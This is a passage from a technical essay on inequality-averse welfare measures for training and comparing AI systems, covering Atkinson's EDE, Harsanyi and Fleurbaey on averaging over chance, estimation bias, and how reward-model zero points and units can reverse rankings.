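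One of the two new methods did poorly at ε = 1.5, with sharp drops in the number of apples during training. Xu and colleagues saw performance get worse more generally above ε = 1. They explain that the objective then depends heavily on the agents that learn worst, so training becomes unstable if those agents get stuck. Making the updates smaller only partly helped with this.

In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) study systems in which many participants, such as taxi drivers on a ride-hailing platform, compete for shared resources. Their objective adds the platform's return to a measure of the participants' welfare. The α-fair sum is not in the same unit as the return, so they normalise it, which gives Atkinson's EDE.

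Their main theorem shows when the welfare function makes no difference. Suppose all participants face the same situations, choices and rewards. Shuffling them at random before any policy starts leaves the platform's return and the participants' average unchanged, but gives everyone the same expected return, so the EDE can't fall. Therefore, as long as the policy ignores who is who, the developer can train on the plain average and the result is also best at every ε.

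*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that we should average over luck before measuring inequality. If we do, and model A's two halves differ only in which half the system happened to favour, a shuffled version of A would beat B at every ε. If the halves differ because they speak different languages, shuffling doesn't help, and the choice between A and B depends on ε again.

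### Benefits close to zero and small batches

A person whose benefit is close to zero can take over the training. Suppose one user saves 16 hours and we lower the other user's benefit from 4 hours to almost nothing. The table shows the second user's weight, under the EDE and under the α-fair sum:

| Second user's benefit | EDE, ε = 1 | Sum, ε = 1 | EDE, ε = 2 | Sum, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.06 |
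| 1 hour | 2 | 1 | 1.77 | 1 |
| 0.01 hours | 20 | 100 | 2.0 | 10,000 |

Under the EDE, the weight stays below a ceiling of *n*^(1/(ε−1)) when ε is above 1. At ε = 2, that ceiling is 2 for two users and 1,000 for a thousand users. When ε is 1 or less, there is no ceiling. Consistent with this, *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) found in an experiment with simulated games that small errors in people's benefits had little effect on estimates of the EDE when ε was above 2. It also explains why larger errors are expected when ε is between 0 and 1 or just above 1.

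However, the ceiling does not fix the imbalance between people. In the last row at ε = 2, the second user counts about 2.6 million times as much as the first under either objective, so the system learns almost nothing from the first user's conversations.

A common remedy is to add a constant to every benefit, as Xu and colleagues do with ν. This limits each weight in their sum to at most 1/ν^ε. If ν is small, weights can still be large, and their guarantee then requires smaller policy updates. Increasing ν makes training steadier but can change which distribution ranks higher, and as ν goes to infinity the objective reverts to the plain average.

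Having too little data can also make the weights wrong. Suppose a group's benefit is equally likely to be 2 or 6 in any conversation, so its true average is 4. At ε = 1, its weight should be proportional to 1/4, or 0.25. A developer who estimates the average from one conversation will use 1/2 or 1/6, which average 0.33. With two conversations the average weight is 0.29, and with four it is 0.27. The weight is too high on average because underestimating the benefit raises it by more than overestimating lowers it. The excess is larger for groups with more variable benefits or fewer conversations in the batch, so these groups can get too much weight relative to others.

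Larger batches reduce this bias but need more data. According to Ganesh and Aggarwal, earlier training methods of this type needed 16 times as much data to halve the shortfall from the best policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs only 4 times. They found two ways to reduce the requirement to 4 times. One is to draw mostly small batches and occasionally a large one, with each doubling in size half as likely as the last. The method corrects its first estimate of the weight by the difference between the estimates from the full batch and from half of it, scaled up because large batches are rare. On average this gives the same weight as always using the largest batch, with much less data.

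The other way is to use an objective smooth enough that doubling the batch size roughly halves the bias, as in the example, so simple estimates are enough. Atkinson's function is smooth enough if every benefit stays above some fixed positive level, so the main difficulty is again benefits close to zero.

### Telling inequality from measurement error

Even a developer who never trains on the EDE needs to estimate it to compare finished models, and measurement errors can look like inequality. Suppose two people each save 9 hours, but their savings are recorded as 14 and 4. The average is still 9, but at ε = 1 the EDE is the square root of 56, or about 7.5, and the index is 0.17. A developer with these records for model B and accurate figures for model A would wrongly rank A, with an EDE of 8, above B.

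Averaging repeated measurements helps. If each reading is equally likely to be 14 or 4 and the developer averages four readings per person, the index for a large population falls to about 0.04. Gross errors are harder to average away. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) cites work by the economists Frank Cowell and Maria-Pia Victoria-Feser, who found that even a tiny share of wildly wrong entries, such as typing errors, can bias measures that satisfy the transfer principle and can be broken down by subgroup.

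Sampling too few people has the opposite effect. If we pick two of model A's users at random, half the time both come from the same half of the user base, and the index is 0. Otherwise it is 0.20 at ε = 1. The average estimate is therefore 0.10, half the true value. *Closed-form formulas for the biases of the Theil and Atkinson index estimators* (2025) gives the exact size of this bias at ε = 1 for benefits that follow a gamma distribution. For the exponential distribution, a special case of the gamma, the true index is 0.44, but the estimate averages 0.21 with two people, 0.39 with ten and 0.43 with a hundred. *Bias in estimating Theil, Atkinson, and dispersion indices for gamma mixture populations* (2025) extends the formula to populations with distinct groups, which is closer to model A.

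Small-sample corrections seem to work less well for Atkinson's index than for Gini's. In the simulations from *Mind the Income Gap* (2021), a correction reduced the average understatement of the Atkinson index at ε = 1 from 14.6% to 9.4%, and of the Gini index from 7.7% to 0.4%.

The two errors do not necessarily cancel. A developer with a fixed measurement budget has to balance them, because taking more readings per person means sampling fewer people.

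Predicting benefits with a machine-learning model, such as a reward model, introduces another bias. These models often pull extreme predictions toward the average to reduce random error, which makes benefits look more equal than they are. Escanciano and Terschuur (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning U-Statistics*, used the Gini index of predicted incomes in 29 European countries to measure how unequal incomes would be if they depended only on circumstances such as parental education and sex. The usual method, which applies the index directly to the predictions, understated this inequality by up to 10 percentage points.

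Their method adds a correction that makes the result insensitive to small errors in the predictions. It also predicts each person's income with a model trained on other people. The second step is awkward for the Gini index, which compares people in pairs. If we split six people into two groups of three and compare only within groups, we lose 9 of the 15 pairs, so Escanciano and Terschuur divide up the pairs instead of the people. The Atkinson index should be easier to correct this way, because it needs only averages over individuals, and debiasing methods for such averages already exist.

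Another approach avoids estimating each person's benefit precisely. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows how to approximate Nash welfare from a few moments, which are the population averages of the benefits, their squares, their cubes and so on. The benefits must lie in a known positive range. If the largest is four times the smallest, the bound on the approximation error shrinks at least threefold with each further moment. This approach could also help with measurement error. If we measure each person twice with independent errors, the product of the two readings equals, on average, the square of the true benefit. In the example with a true benefit of 9, the products average 81, while the squares of single readings average 106.

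### How much data the EDE requires

For some populations no practical amount of data is enough. A result from Cousins implies that if a system always succeeds for one group and rarely for another of the same size, a developer may need about 7,500 conversations with the second group to estimate the geometric mean of the two success rates to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Estimating a very low success rate equally precisely takes only a few hundred conversations.

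Unequal group sizes make this much worse. Suppose the second group contains 10% of users. If its success rate is one in ten billion, the weighted geometric mean is 0.1, but if its success rate is zero, the mean is 0. No realistic test could distinguish these cases. Estimates of malfare don't have this problem.

High values of ε cause a related problem when benefits vary continuously. *The arithmetic-harmonic inequality index* (2026) notes that its formula for the Atkinson index of a gamma distribution holds only if ε is less than the distribution's shape parameter plus 1. For the exponential distribution, this limit is 2. At or above the limit, people with almost no benefit reduce the true EDE to zero, although any finite sample in which all benefits are positive gives an EDE above zero.

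If all benefits lie between known positive limits, the developer can say how far off an estimate might be. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) shows that a power mean multiplies an error in people's benefits by at most the ratio of the highest possible benefit to the lowest. The Kolm–Pollak EDE doesn't increase the error.

Pardeshi and colleagues also use the fact that the EDE never falls when someone's benefit rises, so putting each person's lowest plausible benefit into the formula gives a lower bound on the EDE, and putting in the highest gives an upper bound. If we know model A's benefits only to within an hour, its EDE at ε = 1 could be anywhere from 6.7 to 9.2, so we can't yet say that B, at 9, is better. Once we know them to within half an hour, the range narrows to 7.4 to 8.6, and we can say that B is better. Their bounds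 remain valid no matter when the developer stops collecting data.

### Maximising the EDE or capping the index

A developer could maximise the average while keeping the Atkinson index under a cap, instead of maximising the EDE. If the cap equals the index of the policy with the highest EDE, this method leads to that same policy, because any policy within the cap with a higher average would also have a higher EDE. Cousins therefore describes maximising the EDE as a way of choosing the cap automatically. A developer who sets the cap beforehand can easily pick a different one.

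Suppose a third model saves half its users 13 hours and the other half 6.5. At ε = 1, its average is 9.75, its index is 0.06 and its EDE is 9.2. The different rules then select:

| Rule at ε = 1 | Selected model |
|---|---|
| Highest EDE | Third model |
| Highest average with an index of at most 0.20 | A |
| Highest average with an index of at most 0.10 | Third model |
| Highest average with an index of at most 0.05 | B |

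A cap on the index has no effect until the index reaches it, and beyond that no gain in the average can compensate for the added inequality. The EDE, for a given average, falls whenever inequality rises. A cap makes sense if a regulator has set a legal limit, but otherwise it is hard to see why an index of 0.20 should be acceptable and 0.21 unacceptable.

The sharp cutoff also makes it hard to choose a classifier from limited data. In an example from Cousins, three classifiers have average benefits of 1, 2 and 3. The first is perfectly equal, the second has an index just below the cap, and the third has one just above it. The averages are far apart, but the developer has to measure the index very precisely to know which classifiers are allowed. As the indices of the second and third get closer to the cap, the amount of data needed grows without limit. A developer who maximises the EDE may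 also be unable to tell two close candidates apart, but picking the wrong one then lowers the EDE very little.

During training, developers can enforce a cap on the index by subtracting a penalty from the average. The penalty is λ times the amount by which the index exceeds the cap, and developers raise λ until the policy meets the cap. For model A at ε = 1 with a cap below 0.20, the weights are 0.5 − 0.015λ for the 16-hour half and 0.5 + 0.06λ for the 4-hour half. When λ is above about 33 hours, the first weight is negative and training rewards the system for giving its better-off users worse answers, which never happens when training on the EDE.

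## Averaging over chance and averaging over people

A trained policy assigns probabilities to answers, so each user faces a lottery. The training loop in the last section estimated each person's average benefit and then applied the welfare function to those averages. A developer could instead apply the welfare function to the benefits people receive in each random outcome, and then average welfare across outcomes.

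Suppose a coin toss decides which half of model A's users save 16 hours and which half save 4. Before the toss everyone expects 10 hours, so the EDE of the expectations is 10 at every ε, and A beats model B's certain 9. But however the coin lands, half the users have 16 and the other half 4. At ε = 1 the EDE of that distribution is 8, so the expected EDE is also 8, and A loses to B. Writing E for the average over chance, the two quantities are

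EDE of expectations = EDE(E[*u*₁], …, E[*u*ₙ])

expected EDE = E[EDE(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)]

The two are equal at ε = 0. When ε is positive, the first is at least as high as the second, and the gap can be large enough to reverse a decision, as it does here.

### Harsanyi's argument for a plain sum

John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took it for granted that we should add up people's welfare, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued for it with the theorem outlined earlier, which has three premises:

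1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of some utility over chance.
2. Society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some measure of its own.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. To see why, treat hours saved as utilities for now. By the third premise, the social value *V* of a lottery can depend only on what each person expects from it. By the second, the value of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their values. For the coin version of model A, these two facts give

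*V*(10, 10) = ½*V*(16, 4) + ½*V*(4, 16)

If society treats the two halves alike, the terms on the right are equal, so *V*(16, 4) = *V*(10, 10). Society is then indifferent between giving one half 16 hours and the other 4, and giving both 10, so it cannot be averse to inequality. The same reasoning applies to any two lists of utilities and any odds, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) satisfies the equation in every case.

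The three premises alone allow some people to count more than others. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's reason for equal weights, which is that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society would maximise the arithmetic mean of utilities.

A plain sum of utilities can still favour equal hours. If each user's utility is the square root of hours saved, the coin version of A gives everyone an expected utility of 3, the same as B. If it is the logarithm, every user prefers B. Harsanyi's rule therefore penalises unequal hours exactly as much as users dislike gambling with their own hours. This holds only if the developer has measured utility through choices between lotteries. *The Sign Estimator* uses the theorem to justify averaging utilities in RLHF, but notes in a footnote that its own utilities describe fixed outcomes.

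From here on, assume that hours are the right utilities, so that every user would rather have an expected 10 than a certain 9.

### The value of a fair chance

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's second premise in 1967, using an example that *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) sets out. We can give a prize worth 4 to Ann, or toss a coin to decide whether she or Bob gets it. The sum of expected utilities is 4 in both cases. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. But if a society follows expected utility and considers it equally good for Ann or Bob to win, it cannot value the toss more than either outcome.

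The EDE of expectations is consistent with Diamond's view. At ε = 1, it gives the coin version of A a score of 10 and a version that always favours the same half a score of 8. The last section's result that shuffling makes ε irrelevant for identical users also depends on taking expectations first.

A developer who follows this rule is inconsistent, because they pick the coin version of A over B while rating both of its possible outcomes below B. An adviser who shared the developer's values and knew how the coin would land would recommend B either way. Fleurbaey gives a climate example in which either the extreme latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, or the reverse. Both outcomes are much worse than no climate change, but if nobody's expected utility falls, the change counts as harmless under the rule.

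The developer also faces a problem after the coin lands, because it sees 16 and 4, rates the situation at 8, and wants to toss again or switch to B. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied in 1992 that later decisions can take the past into account, so people who have already had their chance are not owed another. This removes the reason to toss again, but the original choice still leads to an outcome the developer rates below B.

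The philosopher John Broome suggested counting a fair chance as part of what a person gets. On that view, Ann's and Bob's utilities in the coin case are not simply 4 and 0, so Diamond's example no longer contradicts Harsanyi. If a fair chance added 49 minutes a month to every user's benefit, the coin version of A would match B at ε = 1 even after the toss. That seems like a lot for a toss most users would never hear about, though perhaps not for a lottery over a scarce good such as a medical treatment.

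### Fleurbaey's expected EDE

Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. They can keep society's choices consistent by applying Atkinson's *f* to each person's final benefit and averaging the total over chance. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico defended an approach of this kind in 2006. At ε = 1, this approach ranks B above the coin version of A, even though every user prefers the coin version. One can defend this ranking because half the users will end up with less under the coin version than B would have given them.

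The defence fails when everyone shares the same luck. Suppose a coin toss decides whether all users save 16 hours or all save 4, and every user prefers this toss to a certain 9. The average of log 16 and log 4 is log 8, so the rule values the toss at 8 hours and picks the certain 9 instead. A function meant to penalise inequality has made the developer more cautious than the users, even though every user gets the same result either way.

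Fleurbaey avoids this by averaging the EDE instead of *f*. When everyone shares the same luck, the EDE is 16 or 4, and its average is 10. The sum of logarithms and the geometric mean rank distributions identically if outcomes are certain, so choosing between them then affects only the units. When outcomes depend on chance, the choice can change which model ranks highest.

At ε = 1, the rules score the options as follows:

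| Rule | A always favours the same half | Coin picks A's favoured half | Coin gives everyone 16 or everyone 4 | B | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | Inequality aversion |
| EDE of expectations | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9 | Consistent choice under risk |
| Average of *f*, converted to hours | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | Unanimity, even when luck is shared |
| Expected EDE | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 | Unanimity when luck creates inequality |

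Fleurbaey derives the expected EDE from three conditions that are each hard to reject. First, a lottery is better than another if it gives a better distribution however chance turns out. Second, if everyone shares the same luck, the lottery that everyone prefers is better. Third, if there is no risk, a distribution that gives everyone more is better. Fleurbaey then replaces each possible outcome with one in which everyone gets its EDE. The coin version of A becomes "everyone gets 8" on heads and "everyone gets 8" on tails. By the first condition, this change makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Everyone now shares the same luck, so by the second condition we can compare expected values.

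Overruling unanimous users still needs a justification. Fleurbaey's is that the users agree only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, half of them would prefer B. The developer already knows that half the users will save 16 hours and half will save 4, though not which users will be in which half. When all users share the same luck, the developer doesn't know how many hours they will save either, so it can't overrule them on these grounds.

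The less obvious drawback is that people whom a decision does not affect can change which option is chosen. Suppose Ann can save 9 hours for certain or take an even chance of saving 16 or 4. If she is the only user, the expected EDE is higher for the gamble, at 10 against 9. At ε = 1, the two options tie if we add one user whose hours are fixed, and the certain 9 wins if we add two. At ε = 2, the other users' hours matter as well as their number. With one other user, Bob, who saves 4 hours either way, the certain option wins by 5.5 to 5.2, but if Bob saves 100 hours, the gamble wins by 17.6 to 16.5.

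Past generations are the clearest case of people whom no decision affects, and it would be odd to need their living standards to decide what to do now. We could require the developer to ignore unaffected people who face no risk, but this conflicts with inequality aversion. Compare three options:

- Bob has a certain 10 hours, while Ann has an even chance of 16.1 or 4.1.
- Both have a certain 10.
- Both share an even chance of 12.9 or 6.9.

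If we ignore Bob when his hours stay the same, the gamble for Ann alone is better than a certain 10 hours each, because she expects 10.1. A certain 10 hours each is better than the shared gamble, from which each expects 9.9, so Ann's gamble should be better than the shared one. But at ε = 1 the shared gamble has the higher EDE on both heads (12.9 to 12.7) and tails (6.9 to 6.4). Fleurbaey proves, from weaker premises than Harsanyi's, that ignoring unaffected people in this way, together with consistent choice, leads back to a weighted sum of expected utilities.

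*Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) finds that a narrower requirement, independence of the utilities of the dead, allows only a utilitarian rule or a special multiplicative one. The geometric mean is a product, which is why, at ε = 1, only the number of unaffected users mattered in Ann's case and not how much they saved.

Rank weights reduce the conflict with unanimity. If luck never changes who is better off than whom, a generalized Gini function is a fixed weighted sum, so it gives the same result whether we average over chance or over people first. Suppose one fair coin toss decides everyone's hours. Half of users get 20 on heads and 12 on tails, and the other half get 6 on heads and 2 on tails. With weights of 3/4 on the worse-off half and 1/4 on the better-off half, the Gini figure is 7 in either order. Atkinson's EDE at ε = 1 is 8 if we average over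 chance first and 7.9 if we do so last. Fleurbaey shows that, among continuous rules that treat people alike, only Gini-type rules respect unanimity whenever luck leaves the ranking unchanged while also keeping choices consistent.

### The same dispute in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train systems on several rewards at once call the EDE of expectations a "scalarised expected return" and the expected EDE an "expected scalarised return". *AETDICE* (2026) presents them as the two standard criteria.

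*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses expected welfare rather than the welfare of expected benefits. In its example, one policy gives a benefit of 1 to one of two users, chosen with equal probability, and 0 to the other. Another policy always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The first policy has the higher Nash welfare when calculated from expected benefits, but its Nash welfare is zero in every run. Fan and colleagues do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run.

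*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* states instead that only the welfare of expected returns can properly guarantee fair treatment. It gives little argument for this beyond the non-linearity of the welfare function, but the function is non-linear under either approach. Its method also optimises expected welfare, the quantity the paper rejects. At each step, the method rewards the system for the rise in the welfare of everyone's running totals. Over a run, these rises add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare, so maximising their average over runs maximises expected welfare. The paper calls this equivalent to its stated objective, but in general it isn't. For the coin version of A at ε = 1, the two differ by 2 hours.

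The method is useful because it leaves the original policy unchanged. A second network scores each action by its effect on welfare, and the system shifts its probabilities toward high-scoring actions. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, this gave more balanced populations than training on the Gini function from the start. It did less well in a simulation with four crops, where it raised one agent's total harvest from 700 to 804 but left the least-harvested crop at almost zero. An agent trained on the Gini function harvested 483 in total, including 52 of its least-harvested crop.

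Expected welfare is harder to optimise than the welfare of expected benefits. Fan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can in general get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare, even when the environment contains no randomness. Their proof turns the allocation of indivisible goods into a training problem, with one item to hand out at each step. A developer who takes expectations first can split an item by giving two people a 50% chance of it each, but one who cares about final benefits has to find a balanced division of whole items.

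### Why the best action depends on the past

Ordinary reinforcement learning divides a long task into steps. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the expected rewards that follow, a relation called the Bellman equation. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this equation does not hold for non-linear functions, because they cannot be applied separately to present and future rewards.

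Suppose model A saves more time for one half of its users in the first month and for the other half in the second. At ε = 1 its EDE is 8 in each month, so a developer who rewards each month's EDE gives A a total of 16 and B a total of 18. But after two months every user of A has saved 20 hours and every user of B only 18, so the monthly rewards penalise A for an inequality that has disappeared by the end.

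To avoid this, the system needs a record of what people have already received. If one user has saved 10 hours and another has saved 2, an extra hour raises the EDE to 5.5 if it goes to the second user, but only to 4.7 if it goes to the first. If their totals were swapped, it would be better to give the hour to the first user, even if nothing else about the situation had changed. Fan and colleagues describe an assistant that buys groceries for a household with different tastes in dessert, where a fair choice this week depends on who got their favourite last week.

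They also show how much a system without memory can lose. In the first step, one of *n* users, chosen at random, gets a benefit of 1. The system must then choose one user to leave out, and everyone else gets 1. A system that remembers who won can leave out the winner, so that everyone finishes with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. A system without memory leaves out the winner with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise somebody finishes with nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so with ten users its expected Nash welfare is 0.1.

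Their algorithm keeps a running total of each user's benefits, predicts each user's future benefits separately, and picks the action that gives the highest welfare when the two are combined. In simulations of a taxi serving several routes and an agent gathering resources, it reached higher Nash welfare than the best fixed weights or a version without running totals. The predictions converge with training, but the resulting policy isn't guaranteed to be the best one, and learning slows as the number of users grows.

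### Serving the same person many times

Kim and colleagues give the usual advice to use expected welfare when a single run matters most and the welfare of expectations when a policy runs many times and rewards accumulate. This advice is easy to misread for systems that serve people, because the relevant count is how often the same person faces the lottery rather than how often the system runs. A medical system that treats a million patients once each runs a million times, but no patient receives the average result.

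If the coin version of A tosses a new coin every month, each user's luck gradually evens out. At ε = 1, the expected EDE of users' monthly averages is 8 after one month, 9 after two (a tie with B), 9.3 after three, and 9.8 after a year. Both orders of averaging therefore end up favoring A. But if the coin is tossed only once, A stays at 8 however long people use it. Randomness in how a chatbot words its answers is like the monthly toss. If chance during training left the model worse at one dialect, that would be like the single toss, because speakers of that dialect would be worse off in every conversation.

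Even when luck averages out over time, a good month may not make up for a bad one. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that assigns three workers to tasks with toxic substances. On the worst task, the most skilled worker absorbs an average dose of 17.5 a day, and the least skilled absorbs 56. The harm from a single day's dose rises most steeply at around 25, and the harm from a month's total at around 400. If the most skilled worker always does the worst task, each day is fairly safe, but the doses add up to 525 over 30 days. Rotating the workers spreads the total but exposes the least skilled one to dangerous single doses. Mertens and colleagues argue that an objective needs to cover several timescales at once, which existing methods do not do.

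An AI system can raise the same difficulty. Hours saved on routine emails probably add up across months, but fifty good answers to medical questions don't offset a dangerous one. A developer could apply the EDE to people's totals over a period in which each person's gains can make up for their losses, and deal with severe single failures separately.

The choice of timescale also affects how often an assistant should ask for clarification. *When to Ask a Question* models a user with *n* yes-or-no preferences about the output. The assistant asks about *k* of them and guesses the rest, and the user's benefit is *n* minus *k* minus the number of wrong guesses. The study measures welfare over realised outcomes, so a random answer scores the average of the answers it might produce and can never score higher than the best of them. Randomising therefore never helps, and Diamond's fair chance has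 no value in this model. Hedging within a single answer can still help, so an inequality-averse assistant may combine features that suit different groups of users.

As aversion to inequality (ε) rises from zero, the best number of questions can rise and then fall back to none. In this model, a question carries a penalty of 1, the same as a wrong guess, so a user for whom every guess is wrong gets a benefit of zero however many questions the assistant asks. The study also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, with a penalty of 0.3 per question. There the best number of questions was 4 at ε = 0, 9 at ε = 5 and all 10 at ε = 10. With the smaller penalty, a user for whom every guess is wrong gets a benefit of 0.7*k* from *k* questions, so each question helps in the worst case.

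These results treat each interaction as if it were the user's only one. If a user's tastes are typical on some tasks and unusual on others, the wrong guesses are spread across everyone over time, and an assistant judged on users' long-run averages could ask about as few questions as at ε = 0. If the same people have unusual tastes on every task, the assistant keeps guessing wrong for them, and there is still a reason to ask more. If the assistant remembers the answers, one question can serve for ten orders of sushi, with a tenth of the burden per order, so asking more may be worthwhile even for a developer who doesn't care about inequality.

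## The zero point and unit of learned rewards

Hours saved have a true zero and a common unit, and nearly every calculation so far has relied on both. Most developers lack such figures and instead fit a reward model to people's comparisons between answers. These comparisons determine neither the zero nor the unit of the learned reward.

### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, which stays the same when a constant *c* is added to both, so no amount of further data can reveal *c*. The constant can differ between people and even between prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) works with a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, and there too any amount added to all the answers to one prompt cancels out. If a tenant asks for a letter and a programmer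 asks for code, nobody compares the letter with the code, so a developer can't tell from the comparisons which of the two people got more help.

The unit depends on how noisy people's choices are. Suppose people judge the benefits *b*₁ and *b*₂ of two answers with random errors whose typical size is *q*. Then

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*q*))

The standard formula assumes that *q* is 1 for everyone, so the fitted score gap is the benefit gap divided by *q*. For example, suppose two tenants would each save 2 more hours with the plain draft than with the long one. One judges carefully, with a *q* of 1 hour, and picks the plain draft 88% of the time. The other is in a hurry, with a *q* of 2 hours, and picks it 73% of the time. Their fitted gaps are 2 and 1, so the careful tenant seems to gain twice as much from the plain draft.

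More comparisons of the same kind won't establish a unit that different people share, because multiplying someone's benefits and noise by the same number leaves all their choice probabilities unchanged. Response times carry some information about how strong a preference is. But some people are faster than others, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares times only within similar groups of judgments, such as those of a single annotator. These comparisons don't provide a shared unit either.

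### How the wrong zero or unit reverses a decision

Suppose models A and B still save their users 16 and 4 hours and 9 hours each, but the developer sees only scores that are too high by an unknown *c*. At ε = 1, A's EDE is the square root of (16 + *c*)(4 + *c*) and B's is 9 + *c*. Squaring both and cancelling *c*², A ranks higher when

64 + 20*c* > 81 + 18*c*

which means *c* > 8.5. With *c* = 10, for example, A's scores are 26 and 14, and its EDE is 19.08 against 19 for B. The same reversal occurred when every user saved another 20 hours, but here nobody's hours have changed.

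At ε = 2, the ranking reverses when *c* is above 26. A large enough constant reverses it for any finite ε, because the EDE minus the constant approaches the plain average as *c* grows. In this example, adding 8.5 to every score at ε = 1 produces a tie, just as lowering ε to 0.5 does when the scores are true hours. A developer could argue carefully for ε = 1 and then cancel part of its effect by choosing a constant.

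Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. At ε = 0.25, A ranks higher in hours, at 9.5 against 9. If every score is 4 too low, B ranks higher, at 5 against 4.8. If every score is 10 too low, A's scores are 6 and −6, B's are both −1, and Atkinson's formula no longer works. At ε = 1, the formula uses logarithms, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Multiplying the scores together instead would rank two people at −2 above two people at −1, because the products are 4 and 1. At ε = 2, the reciprocals of 6 and −6 cancel, so calculating the EDE would require dividing by zero.

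The wrong unit can be just as misleading. Call the users who save 16 hours under A the better-served half and the others the worse-served half. Suppose the worse-served half answer more consistently, so their fitted scores are *k* times too large. For any ε except 1, Atkinson's function gives

*f*(*ku*) = *k*^(1−ε) *f*(*u*)

so everything that happens to this half counts *k*^(1−ε) times as much. At ε = 2 that means 1/*k* times as much, and B loses its lead once *k* passes about 2.86. With *k* = 3, A's scores are 16 and 12 and B's are 9 and 27. A now looks fairly equal and B looks unequal, and their EDEs are 13.7 and 13.5.

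Consistent answers give people more influence when ε is below 1 and less when it is above 1. Anyone who understood this could exploit it. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), which is about sharing resources such as road space, warns that people will exaggerate their needs if a system gives priority according to absolute urgency. Under Atkinson's function with ε above 1, people would instead have an incentive to understate how much they benefit.

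### Which rules keep their rankings

Sen studied the general form of this problem in 1970, and Kevin Roberts extended the analysis in 1980. They listed changes to people's utilities that carry no real information and asked which welfare functions give the same ranking before and after. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) reviews the results. The table applies their test to the rules covered so far. If a ranking can change, the cell gives the point where the better model switches between A and B. In the last two columns, only the worse-served half's scores change.

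| Rule | Same amount added for everyone | Same multiplier for everyone | Different amounts added | Different multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (ε = 0) | Keeps ranking | Keeps ranking | Keeps ranking | Above 1.4 |
| Nash welfare (ε = 1) | Above 8.5 | Keeps ranking | Above 2.4 | Keeps ranking |
| Other positive ε (here 2) | Above 26 | Keeps ranking | Above 3.9 | Above 2.86 |
| Kolm–Pollak (κ = 0.1) | Keeps ranking | Below 0.57 | Above 2.5 | Above 3.5 |
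| Maximin | Keeps ranking | Keeps ranking | Above 5 | Above 2.25 |

When A and B are compared by their mean scores, adding a constant to one person's scores raises both means equally, so A stays 1 ahead. Multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive number changes the size of A's lead but can't reverse it. Using a different multiplier for each person can reverse it, because people with larger multipliers count for more in the mean.

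Nash welfare is a product, so a multiplier on even one person's rewards appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, but an added amount doesn't. With other positive values of ε, a multiplier still cancels if it is the same for everyone, but unequal multipliers change people's relative weights.

The Kolm–Pollak EDE is designed so that adding the same constant to everyone's scores doesn't change the ranking. But adding *c* to only one group's scores divides that group's weight by e^(κ*c*), which can change the ranking. Multiplying everyone's scores by the same number can also change it if the developer forgets to adjust κ, as in the conversion from hours to working days.

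Maximin depends only on how the worst-off people fare. Changing the zero point or unit of everyone's rewards in the same way leaves the same people at the bottom, but changes that differ between people can alter who is worst off.

None of the rules keeps its ranking in both of the last two columns, yet comparisons cannot rule out either kind of change. Sen proved that no acceptable rule can keep its ranking under both. The better-served half prefer A and the worse-served half prefer B, and we can shift and stretch each half's scores separately to produce any numbers that preserve those two preferences. If a rule ranks A and B using only people's scores for those two options, and none of these changes affects its ranking, it can respond only to who prefers which. Kenneth Arrow had already shown in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule based only on such preferences cannot always produce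 a consistent ranking and follow unanimous preferences without making one person a dictator.

Atkinson's function needs more than a shared unit and a shared but arbitrary zero. In an example from Roberts, society judges utilities of 8 and 14 to be exactly as good as 10 and 10. On an arbitrary scale, halving every utility and adding 5 cannot change that judgment, so 9 and 12 must also be as good as 10 and 10, and by similar steps so must 6 and 18. Each unit one person loses therefore requires a gain of two units for the other, however wide the gap becomes. Under Atkinson's EDE, the required gain per unit lost grows as the gap widens. At ε = 1, if both people start at 10, a loss of 1 for one person requires a gain of 1.1 for the other, and a loss of 4 requires a gain of 6.7. For a rule to become more demanding as one person gets closer to having nothing, zero must actually represent having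 nothing. Roberts calls such a reference point an independent norm.

### Choosing a constant in advance

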